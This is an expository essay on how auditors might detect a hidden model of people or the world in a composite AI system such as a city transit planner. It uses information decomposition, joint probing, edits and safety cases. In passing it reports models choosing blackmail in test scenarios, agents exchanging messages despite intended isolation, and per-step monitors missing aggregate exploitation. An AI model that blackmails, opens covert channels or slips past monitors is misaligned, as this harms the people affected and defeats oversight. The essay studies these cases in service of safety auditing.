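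Selectivity is a useful warning, but it doesn't always rank probes reliably. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to probe a language model. The method learned random labels with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. The researchers' other experiments showed the opposite. They questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the representation also contributes. A module that identifies the route precisely will therefore make any probe appear to be memorising.

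### Why a linear probe can miss everything

A linear probe multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers 1 if the total is above zero. For the two coins, the total is w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + b. To get all four cases of XOR right, the probe would have to satisfy these conditions:

- b ≤ 0, because two zeros should give 0;
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, because a single 1 should give 1;
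- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, because two ones should give 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least zero. This contradicts the last condition. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, and the usual training does worse, because the linear probe with the lowest loss sets both weights to zero and gives every case a probability of one half. An auditor who joined the modules' states but used a linear probe would conclude that the coins hold no information about Y.

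A probe with a layer of intermediate units needs only two of them to compute XOR, but such probes are also better at memorising. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a probe with 1,000 intermediate units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A probe with ten units scored 97.2% and 80.6%. An auditor should therefore start with a small nonlinear probe and add units only if its control scores stay low. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random inputs or units during training, did not reliably make the probes more selective.

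A small probe will miss some joint information. To recover the van's hidden road probabilities, for example, it would have to learn subtraction that wraps around at 101. An auditor who didn't know the scheme might well report that the modules held only noise, even though knowing it would let them read the probabilities at once.

When a joint probe succeeds, a further check shows whether it depends on combinations of module states. The check pairs one module's state from one example with another module's state from a different example that has the same label. This preserves each module's relation to the label but breaks the relation between the modules. In the coin case, the accuracy of a probe that computes XOR falls to 50%. In the grid case, accuracy doesn't change, because every example labelled with a given cell has the same row and column. The check can therefore distinguish synergistic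 information from fragmented information without a full decomposition.

### Three scores for a group of agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposed three tests that use records of behaviour and need no trained probe. In the formulas below, Xₖ is what agent k does at a given step, V is some summary of the whole group at that step, and a prime marks the value a fixed number of steps later.

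Emergence capacity is Syn, the synergistic part of the mutual information I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) between two agents' current states, Xᵢ and Xⱼ, and their joint future, T = (Xᵢ′, Xⱼ′). Riedl calculates it for every pair of agents and takes the median as the group's score.

The practical criterion compares how well the summary predicts its own future with how well the agents predict it one at a time:

S = I(V; V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ; V′)

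The coalition test considers three agents. I₃ is the information that all three together give about V′, and G₃ is what they add to the most informative pair:

G₃ = I₃ − max(I₁₂, I₁₃, I₂₃)

Four invented systems show what these scores detect. Each has three modules. Every value is a fair coin toss unless the table lists it as persisting, and V consists of whatever persists.

| What persists from step to step | Emergence capacity | Practical criterion | G₃ |
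|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the number of ones among three coins is odd | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One bit, which all three modules copy | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Three separate bits, one in each module | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the three-coin case, which a test of pairs misses. In the third row, the system contains one bit of synergy, but the practical criterion is negative because the formula subtracts the shared bit once for every module that has it. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative score as inconclusive.

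The last row matters most for interpreting Riedl's results. Each module just repeats its own bit, so the modules do not interact. Emergence capacity is still 1 under Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, which Riedl uses in his main analysis, but it is 0 if independent sources count as having no redundancy. The grid has the same ambiguity. A positive score is therefore evidence of interaction only when compared with a baseline that keeps each agent's own habits but removes the links between agents.

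### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl's agents played a game that other researchers had designed for people. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know how many others there are or what the others guess. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents all respond the same way, the total moves in steps of ten and usually jumps back and forth across the target. For the group to succeed, some agents have to adjust differently from others.

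In a first round of 7,150 games, Riedl varied the size of the group and the randomness of the model's answers. Each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. He then ran 600 games with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added an invented identity, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt added an identity and also told the agents to consider what the others might guess and complement those guesses.

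Riedl subtracted an equal share of the hidden number from each guess to find how far the agent was above or below its share. The summary V was the group's total error. He split each quantity into a high half and a low half, and looked one round ahead.

He compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which kept the total but destroyed any stable roles. Another rearranged the rounds in blocks, which disrupted coordination over time. To correct the scores, he removed each agent's trend and subtracted the median score of the shuffled data.

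On the practical criterion, the corrected scores were above zero under all three prompts, though only narrowly for theory of mind (p = 0.02). But when the groups were tested individually, only 3.5% passed at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from pooling hundreds of games, and an auditor could not use it to identify a particular group as synergistic.

Emergence capacity was clearer in individual groups, with 37% passing under the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with theory of mind. But which groups passed depended on the baseline. When Riedl used three bins instead of two and removed linear trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups failed. When he compared the groups with simulated agents that use binary search, only the theory-of-mind groups passed. He considers this comparison stricter because it removes the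 effect of each agent following the feedback independently.

The prompts differed most sharply on the coalition test, where three agents together predicted the group's next error only under the theory-of-mind prompt. Under that prompt, G₃ was about zero, so the best pair was about as informative as all three. Riedl concludes that these groups became predictable because their members aligned with the common feedback, without any irreducible three-way pattern. Agents with personas also took on more stable roles, and the roles were even more stable when the agents were told to consider the others. The particular personas in a group made no detectable difference.

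None of this changed GPT-4.1's overall success rate significantly. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 games per prompt. The table lists the prompts under which the corrected scores were significantly above zero.

| Model | Success: plain / persona / theory of mind | Emergence capacity | Practical criterion |
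|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | Persona | Plain |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | Persona | All three |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | Plain, theory of mind | Persona, theory of mind |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | All three | Persona, theory of mind |

The larger models generally show more synergy than the smallest, but no prompt produces it consistently on both tests. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often got stuck trying to reconcile the feedback with its own search, so Riedl had to instruct it to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

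These results concern coordination. The targets were the agents' own next guesses and the error those guesses produced, so a high score means that the group's behaviour helps predict its own later behaviour, not that the group holds information about anything outside itself.

The game does contain one outside fact, the hidden number. When a group succeeds, its ten final guesses add up to that number, although no agent could work out the number from its own guess. The guesses are then a distributed representation of the state, which anyone can read by adding them up. One would measure how this representation develops by using the raw guesses as sources and the hidden number as the target, across many games. Riedl's published analysis doesn't do this, and even a positive result wouldn't show a world model, since the number never changes during a game.

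### Synergy among attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied the same mathematics inside single networks, to attention heads and to experts, the subnetworks among which some language models divide their work. They gave several open models prompts ranging from correcting grammar to comforting a bereaved friend, and had them write 100 tokens in reply. At every token, they recorded the overall size of each head's or expert's output as a single number. They then calculated how much synergistic and redundant information each pair of heads or experts carried from one token to the next, and ranked the individual heads or experts by their balance of synergy and redundancy.

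Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the first and last. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In a model saved repeatedly during training, it was absent at first and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the units reduced scores on competition mathematics more than adding noise to random or redundant units. In a small mathematical model, reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only the other half. There was no such difference when the model was trained on worked solutions.

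Riedl and Rosas cite these findings alongside the guessing game as evidence that information decomposition can describe parts of a network, groups of agents and teams of people with AI in the same terms. As evidence about distributed models, the findings share the game's limitation, because the targets were the units' own later activity. They are also further from content than the guesses were, because the size of a head's output shows how active the head is, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture what a head encodes. Attention heads, like layers, aren't modules either.

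### Choosing a target outside the system

Riedl and Rosas point out that the theory doesn't determine which parts, target, time interval or definition of redundancy to use. An auditor can therefore keep the method and choose a target that the safety claim is about. Let M₁ to Mₙ be the modules' states, A the action the system takes, and Y′ something that happens afterwards. The gain from reading the modules together is

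D = I(M₁, …, Mₙ; Y′ | A) − max I(Mᵢ; Y′ | A)

where the maximum is over single modules. The vertical bar means that the calculation compares cases with the same action. Without this condition, the planner would seem to predict complaints whenever it caused them. A module's state determines which notice goes out, and a rude notice draws complaints, so the state would predict complaints even if nothing in the planner represented how people react to rudeness.

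| Kind of model | Possible target Y′ | Action A |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Whether the harbour bus meets the ferry | Hold or release the bus |
| Human model | Whether passengers complain the next morning | The notice issued |
| Self-model | Whether the route solver fails on its next task | The task it receives |

The data must include different actions in similar circumstances. If the planner always apologises for long delays, its records can't show what its modules would predict for a long delay without an apology. If the target were a present fact, such as how crowded a stop is now, the same calculation would detect only a state representation.

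D can be positive whether the model is fragmented or synergistic, so it suits an auditor who wants to know whether the modules together hold more than any single module. The auditor should also report the first term, because D is zero when one module already holds everything, even though the system still has the model.

A search found no published study that takes the joint states of several modules as sources and a variable of the environment or a person as the target, though one may exist. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) is similar, but its sources are the present states of a system and its environment, and its target is the system's next state. It can therefore measure how the environment helps shape the system, but not what information the system contains about the environment.

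Researchers have probed single agents for information about a person-like partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studied agents with memory that cook with a partner in the game Overcooked. The researchers trained linear probes on an agent's internal states to predict how good its partner was at different tasks. At the start of a game, these probes did no better than probes trained on random data. Later in the game, agents trained with many partners held a good deal of this information, but agents that couldn't influence their partners held much less. An auditor could apply the same design to several modules by recording all of their states and training probes to predict the passengers' reactions instead of a partner's skill.

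### How far the numbers can be trusted

Estimates of mutual information from limited data are usually too high, because chance patterns look like information. If a source with a possible values and a target with c possible values are unrelated, the estimate from N examples will average about (a − 1)(c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, by a standard approximation. Suppose two modules each have ten possible states, the target is whether people complain, and the modules carry no information about complaints, separately or together. With 1,000 notices, the estimate will still average about 0.006 bits for each module alone and 0.071 bits for the pair, which has 100 possible states. The joint estimate is thus about eleven times either single one, even though the true values are all zero.

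Shuffled baselines, corrected estimators and sorting values into a few bins all reduce this bias, but binning also discards information. Riedl's two bins keep at most one bit per agent, whereas the planner's notice writer computes thousands of numbers for every word. A joint probe can handle more numbers, but on sparse data it too may find patterns that aren't there, so its gain needs testing on new examples.

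The definition of redundancy also affects the answer. The co-information fixes the difference between redundancy and synergy, so every extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy. Another common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source values, which is never less than Williams and Beer's figure. This alternative can therefore only raise estimates of synergy or leave them the same, though Riedl describes it as making them more conservative. Riedl and Rosas report that the guessing game and attention head experiments both used the alternative, but the original papers give Williams and Beer's definition for their main calculations.

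It is sensible to test the whole procedure first on data with a known answer. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) includes a suitable case with a three-bit target. Only one source holds the first bit, and both hold the second. One source holds the third bit masked by a random bit, and the other holds that random bit. A correct procedure should yield one bit each of unique, redundant and synergistic information.

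A full decomposition has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable from six variables onward, so the planner, with its five parts, is about the largest system it can handle. The definitions need care even in smaller systems, since *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that one way of calculating synergy for two sources has to change for three or more. Instead of the full decomposition, researchers can examine pairs or triples and combine the results, at the risk of missing larger patterns, or calculate only the balance between redundancy and synergy. D avoids the growth in terms because it needs only the joint total and one figure per module.

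The result also depends on how a module is tested "alone". Riedl and Rosas discuss people who, with an AI's help, solve problems that neither could solve separately. They count this as synergy by definition, even if the AI merely draws out knowledge that the person already had but didn't express. An auditor should be warier of counting such cases as synergy. The notice writer might show no sign of predicting anger when asked for an ordinary notice, yet predict it well when the orchestrator asks the right question. Comparing outputs would then suggest that the model exists only in the combination, when a better question or a probe of the writer's activations would have found it in one module.

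For the same reason, D can be too large if the single-module probes are poor. A probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a module's state, so subtracting one bound from another doesn't reliably measure the difference. The lower bound for the joint states is still valid on its own. If a joint probe predicts complaints on new notices, beats its controls and accounts for the notice issued, then the planner's modules together contain information about how passengers will react, regardless of which modules hold it.

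## How can one tell whether the system uses such a model?

A joint probe can show that the planner's modules together contain information about passengers' reactions, but the planner may not use that information, much as Lepori and colleagues' models had difficulty using their word maps. Testers can check whether a system uses a model by giving it unusual tasks, or by changing something inside it and watching what it does next.

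### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported the Manhattan experiment that Quanta Magazine described in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks from scratch on directions for taxi rides across a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and the moves between them. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and another from random walks. All three almost always proposed a legal next turn, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

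Making legal moves in a game is weak evidence that a system uses a world model. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and ends only when the board is full. A column stays legal until it fills up, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move.

They therefore used a stricter test. If two different routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network that tracks its position should accept the same continuations after both. The true map scores 1 on this test. Two of the networks scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the random-walk network scored 0.50. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also tested the shortest-route network with detours,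 by sometimes replacing its move with the legal move it ranked lowest. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. They attribute most of the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's position on the map. When a long ride was still far from its destination, which was rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the stricter test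 from 0.52 to 0.69.

That still leaves much of the gap on the stricter test. The defence also covers only the random-walk network, because in the two networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections as reliably.

### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a new task. After training on 10 million simulated solar systems, the network predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which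 depends only on m₁, one of the two masses. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem, a single planet on an ellipse, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers with some noise added during training. When the network received only the two latest positions, linear probes read the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse. The network given 100 positions also made better long-range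 predictions. These probe results don't show that either network used the force or the ellipse to make its predictions.

Both networks contain information that permits prediction, so both have a model in the sense that matters for a safety claim. The models may differ in the range of situations they cover. If the planner had only fitted a curve to past complaints, it could predict next week's complaints, but probably not the response to a kind of notice it had never sent.

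### Competence and its price

These results don't contradict the theorem that general agents contain world models. The orbit network takes no actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The taxi networks accept only one kind of goal, a destination, and often fail to reach it after detours, whereas the theorem assumes competence at many-step goals that can be met in either of two ways. In Manhattan, a given legal move from an intersection always leads to the same next intersection, so every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the theorem's error bound is zero. An agent that met the theorem's conditions there would have to contain an exact street map, but giving good directions on ordinary rides implies much less than that.

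An auditor could use either-or goals to extract a model from an assembled system, but the time required is a serious obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a city define about a million possible states, so ten actions give about 11 trillion transition probabilities. With goals of 250 tries, the auditor could find each switching point in about eight questions by halving the range each time. At a thousand questions a second, finding them all would take about 2,800 years.

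The auditor therefore has to choose a few transitions that the safety claim covers. Testing fifty notices, each paired with one reaction, would take 400 questions. If the planner's answers varied at random and each question had to be asked 100 times, the audit would take 40,000 runs of the whole system. The auditor would also have to restore the shared notes and the store before every run, or earlier questions would become part of the planner's history.

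Even then, the answers are reliable only if the planner is good at achieving these goals, and a city has no reason to build a planner that can make passengers complain exactly three times in ten. The method also doesn't show where the model is, which the auditor can find only by changing the parts.

### Editing the state, a message or a record

Beckmann and colleagues' main test is a clear example of an edit. They put the taxi at an intersection X, one move from its destination, and picked another intersection T that was also one move away but needed a different move. For each intersection, they had calculated a direction u, the average activation when the taxi was there minus the average over all intersections. They then changed the network's activations h to

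h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

In 200 such scenes, the network chose the right move for T 93% of the time. It chose that move 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit. The network therefore uses its representation of the taxi's location to choose moves.

In a composite system, the auditor can edit the orchestrator's activations, a message or a stored record. It is best to change one and hold the others at their original values, because editing a record can also change every message a module writes after reading it.

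*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* reports edits of this kind between two language models. One model knew which of ten codes the task required, and the other had the table of codes. They could communicate only in numbers. When the researchers changed the relevant entry in the table, the first model's answer changed to the new code every time, although its own input had not changed. In another experiment, each model had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time without messages, 80.8% with the correct ones, and 46.8% with messages from a different question. Its accuracy was lower with the wrong messages than with none, which suggests that it relied on their content. However, the researchers had trained the channel separately for each task, so modules connected without such training may not communicate as well.

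An auditor who edits a system to test whether it uses such a model should look for several consequences of each edit, including later ones, because a single changed answer may come from one stored association. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* notes that editing a language model's facts about cheese did not change what it said about particular cheeses. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one altered action changes the history that later decisions depend on, and therefore lets the agents keep playing after an edit.

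### Removing and replacing parts

Removing part of a system shows which abilities depend on that part. The taxi network, for instance, also represents the direction of its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this representation, the network still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant destinations, so the two abilities depend on different information.

Testing a message's effect by leaving it blank can mislead an auditor, as Zhang and Emu show. On grade-school mathematics, a model with 4 billion parameters was 1 point less accurate with a message from another model than without one. That small difference was the sum of two larger effects. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with one about the right problem raised accuracy by 5.17. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the estimates for both effects changed sign,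 so a result for one set of modules may not hold after an upgrade. Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write its own message with the same amount of computation, to check whether a separate sender was needed.

In a replacement test, the auditor swaps a module for one with the same function but a different history. Suppose two cities use planners of the same design, but each city has trained its own orchestrator. If the auditor swaps the orchestrators and each planner begins to treat passengers as the other city's planner did, the orchestrators held the information. Unlike removing a module, replacing it keeps the system running. But the test can fail if the modules have developed private message formats, because the new orchestrator may then misread messages that still contain the model.

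The clearest outcomes would be these:

| Location | Edit | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Actions follow a change in its activations while messages and records stay the same | The ability survives an empty store and blank notes | Another city's orchestrator brings that city's expectations |
| Messages | Actions follow a changed message while the modules and records stay the same | The ability disappears when the message is blank or comes from another day | Fresh copies of the modules regain the ability when they receive the old messages |
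| Storage | Actions follow a changed record | The ability disappears with the records and returns when the auditor restores them | Another city's store brings that city's expectations |

A distributed model would match more than one row. A search found no published study that clears or edits a composite system's memory, or swaps whole modules in this way, to locate a world model, though one may exist.

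### A test on the planner

The rotating buses allow a more specific test. Matching the bus numbers in the complaints with the route solver's records shows that most complaints come from the harbour route rather than the other route, which goes to the market.

The auditor runs a copy of the planner that isn't connected to real signs and gives it 100 identical ten-minute delays on each route. Suppose it apologises for 80 on the harbour route and 20 on the market route. It may have inferred from the two sets of records which passengers are angry. Or it may have learned to favour the harbour in some other way, such as from a rule in the orchestrator's code.

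To distinguish these explanations, the auditor swaps the two bus numbers in every complaint, then restores them and swaps the buses in the solver's records instead, and finally makes both changes together. If the planner combines the records, the results should look like this:

| Complaints | Solver's records | Route that seems angry | Apologies, harbour / market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Harbour | 80 / 20 |
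| Swapped | Original | Market | 20 / 80 |
| Original | Swapped | Market | 20 / 80 |
| Swapped | Swapped | Harbour | 80 / 20 |

The last row is the most informative because the original pattern returns when both edits are made. This suggests that the planner matches the two sets of records, and so uses information that neither contains alone. If the edits had merely confused the planner, two should confuse it at least as much as one. If the harbour got 80 apologies in all four rows, the auditor would test other parts of the system, perhaps by clearing the store and then swapping the orchestrator.

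So far, the test shows only that the planner uses its records to identify the route where people are angry. A model of people should also predict what an apology will do. To test this, the auditor could swap the complaint totals in the log so that apologies seem to be followed by more complaints than plain notices are. If the planner's goal is to reduce complaints and it then stops apologising, it is choosing its notices by their predicted effects on people.

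### How each test can mislead

Removing one part of the system can fail to reveal a model that has a backup. The taxi network estimates its position partly from its representations of several earlier positions, so it can often recover after briefly losing track of its position. In the planner, the orchestrator might have copied "harbour passengers are angry" into a shared note, so clearing the store would change nothing. The auditor can remove parts in pairs, but five parts make ten pairs, and there may be three copies, in which case removing two would still leave one.

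Removing messages can also make a system appear to use a world model when it doesn't, because the system may fail simply from receiving a blank in place of a message. Substituting a message from another occasion avoids this problem, as Cheng and colleagues showed by substituting caches.

Edits can fail because they create states that don't occur in the system's normal use. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes edits to language models' written reasoning in scenarios where the models sometimes chose blackmail. Sentences written by people or taken from other models or contexts hardly changed how often they did so. Sentences that the model itself produced when it redid the step had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overwrote the unnatural edits, so a tester who used only those could have concluded that the reasoning didn't matter.

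An edit's success also depends on how it is made. Beckmann and colleagues' success rate fell from 93% to 49% when they added the new position at strength 1 and subtracted the old one at strength 3. When they took the directions from linear probes instead of averages, it never exceeded 59%.

An edit can also add the model it is meant to detect. If the auditor writes "harbour passengers are angry" into the store and the planner starts apologising to them, this shows only that the planner can use such a sentence. Swapping existing entries is safer because it adds no new kind of information.

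Richens and colleagues also warn that reasoning from edits can be circular. Testers who expect an agent to adapt sensibly to every edit assume it can cope with changed circumstances, which, by Richens and Everitt's result, already requires a causal model. An agent with a good model could also fail the test because it plans poorly.

A negative result is therefore weak evidence. If the planner relied on a human model in one decision out of a thousand, 300 trials would miss it about 74% of the time. Zhang and Emu distinguish an inconclusive result from a negligible effect. To claim that an effect is negligible, an auditor has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Even that claim would cover only the decisions tested. A planner that doesn't use the complaints when writing notices might still use them when deciding which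 route can lose a bus with the least protest.

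## What would a safety argument from missing models have to show?

A failed search for a model is weak evidence that a system lacks one, so designers who rely on the model's absence also have to argue from how they built the system. Engineers in other industries make such arguments in a safety case, which combines claims and evidence to show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start one when development begins and update it until they retire the system.

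A safety case covers only the use it describes. An argument that the transit planner can safely announce closures would not cover the city asking it which routes to cut. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which generative and agentic AI lacks. The planner's store, for example, grows every day, and its orchestrator can send a module a kind of record it has never received before.

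### Why safe parts are not enough

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). One of her best-known cases is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed patients with massive overdoses in the 1980s. It reused software that had done no harm in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which had separate hardware to block an overdose.

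Accidents can also happen when every part does what its designers specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes this point in applying Leveson's approach to AI. Suppose the planner's solver minimises waiting and its notice writer minimises complaints. The notice writer may produce vague notices because they draw fewer complaints than frank ones. Passengers who don't know how long a delay will last could then miss hospital appointments, even though both modules met their specifications.

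*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a formal version of this point with only three capabilities, two of which together unlock a third, forbidden one. An agent with only one of the first two can't reach the forbidden capability, but a pair of agents with one each can. This can't happen if every capability follows from a single earlier one, because one member of the pair could then reach anything the pair can. The paper concludes that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee about the system, however carefully engineers design them. This result doesn't imply that every system of safe parts is unsafe.

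*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents does. Safety is not compositional, and neither is the absence of a human model, as the rotating buses showed. Some simpler properties are compositional. For example, if no module or connecting code can write to storage, the system can't either. A safety argument is therefore easier to check if it starts from limits on what each part can send, receive and keep. Designers could rule out a model that needs both the complaints and the solver's records by showing that no chain of messages brings the two together. The planner would fail this check because its orchestrator can fetch both.

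### The evidence the argument needs

"The planner has no model of people" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that the planner's modules, messages and records together predict complaints about a notice no better than the length of the delay alone. This is probably false for a planner that stores ten years of complaints, so its designers would have to remove the complaints or give up the claim.

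They also need a full inventory of channels and storage. Five parts have 20 possible one-way channels between them, and others lead in from outside. A design document is most likely to omit channels that nobody built for communication, such as the last two here:

| Channel | Intended content | What else it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster to solver | Arrival times | Very little, if the times are whole minutes |
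| Orchestrator to notice writer | Instructions | Anything that fits in the text |
| Store to notice writer | Past notices | Complaints, and a record of the planner's own outputs |
| Streets to forecaster | Positions of buses | Effects of earlier notices on where people board |
| Shared server files | Temporary data | Messages between modules that should have no contact |

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents meant to be isolated during an evaluation were exchanging messages. The incident shows that people can overlook a communication channel, but it isn't evidence that narrow modules would form a world model together, because each agent was a capable model on its own.

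Each channel then needs a limit. Suppose the designers want to keep the notice writer from assembling a table that records, for each of the city's 600 stops, whether an apology reduces complaints there. The table takes up to 600 bits. At 5.9 bits per message, a channel that sends an arrival time every minute could deliver it in 102 minutes. If the writer's record of these messages is erased every hour, it can hold at most about 354 bits at a time. But part of the table could still do harm, and the limit doesn't affect what the writer learned in training.

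The designers also have to test the assembled system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents and their infrastructure together in a controlled environment, configured as for deployment, over many rounds of interaction. Failures that arise from interaction often take time to develop, so single questions would generally miss them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. It also asks developers to set rules for how agents delegate and share context, and to work out how errors could spread and accumulate. Both papers address failures such as cascades and poor coordination. To support a claim about missing models, the designers would also have to probe the modules jointly and edit their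 messages and records.

An auditor could choose the tests using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method of hazard analysis. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, identify the actions that could cause them, and work out how the system could come to take those actions. For the planner, the loss might be a missed hospital appointment, and the unsafe action might be issuing a vague notice about a long delay. The planner could issue such a notice if its log recorded fewer complaints after vague notices, so the auditor would test it with a log like that. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes how to build a safety case from the results of such an analysis.

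The results apply only to the system as it was during the tests. To be 95% confident that the planner relies on a human model in fewer than one decision in a thousand, an auditor needs about 3,000 independent trials without a single case. If the city changes each of the five parts once a month, repeating the trials after every change takes about 180,000 runs a year. The trials would have to be more frequent if the store changed every day, and a new task would also require new trials. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that there is still no established method for auditing combined agents, and that AI governance mostly deals with single models, developers or deployers.

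### Keeping a model from forming

Designers could make the argument easier by building a system that is less able to form a model. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents*, the most effective approach is to eliminate hazards or make them much less likely, for example by reducing complexity and decoupling parts. In the planner, each such measure has a drawback.

Without lasting memory, the planner can't build up a record of how people react, but it also can't reuse last year's bridge notice or learn that the same stop floods every November. The city also loses records it needs to find mistakes. It could keep those records where its staff can read them but no module can, though the planner's notices still wouldn't improve with experience.

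How much a system loses from a narrow message format depends on what the format excludes. Judging by the LatentMAS experiments, requiring plain text instead of caches would mainly slow the system down, but text can still carry a model of people. A forecaster limited to reporting whole minutes can't report that the harbour stop is under water. The city could also replace the notice writer with fixed templates, which would remove most of the system's knowledge of people, but the templates would be little use in an unforeseen emergency.

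If the planner's outputs never return to its inputs, it has less evidence about its own effects. It would then keep issuing a notice that sent people to the wrong stop until somebody intervened. The separation would also be incomplete, because notices change where people board, boarding delays the buses, and the forecaster receives the buses' positions.

A system given short tasks has less need to predict far ahead. But a planner that considers only the next hour can't spread a week of detours fairly across the city. An orchestrator can also join many short tasks into a long plan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the possibility that combining specialised services like Drexler's could overcome the narrow scope, short planning horizons or lack of long-term memory that kept the individual services safe.

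Designers could instead leave the system flexible and check each action as it runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this runtime monitoring the most mature approach to verifying agents' plans, but the monitoring's guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely. Such a monitor could approve a hundred notices one at a time without detecting that together they exploited a model of the passengers.

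### Making the model explicit

The opposite strategy is to assume that a useful system needs a world model and to put that model where people can inspect it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of designs with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. For the planner, the specification might be that the last bus strands somebody at the hospital on at most one night in a thousand, and the verifier would calculate that risk for each proposed timetable.

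The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it doesn't have to be complete. If the specification also forbids misleading notices, the world model has to represent what passengers believe. The guarantee then depends on a human model, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out.

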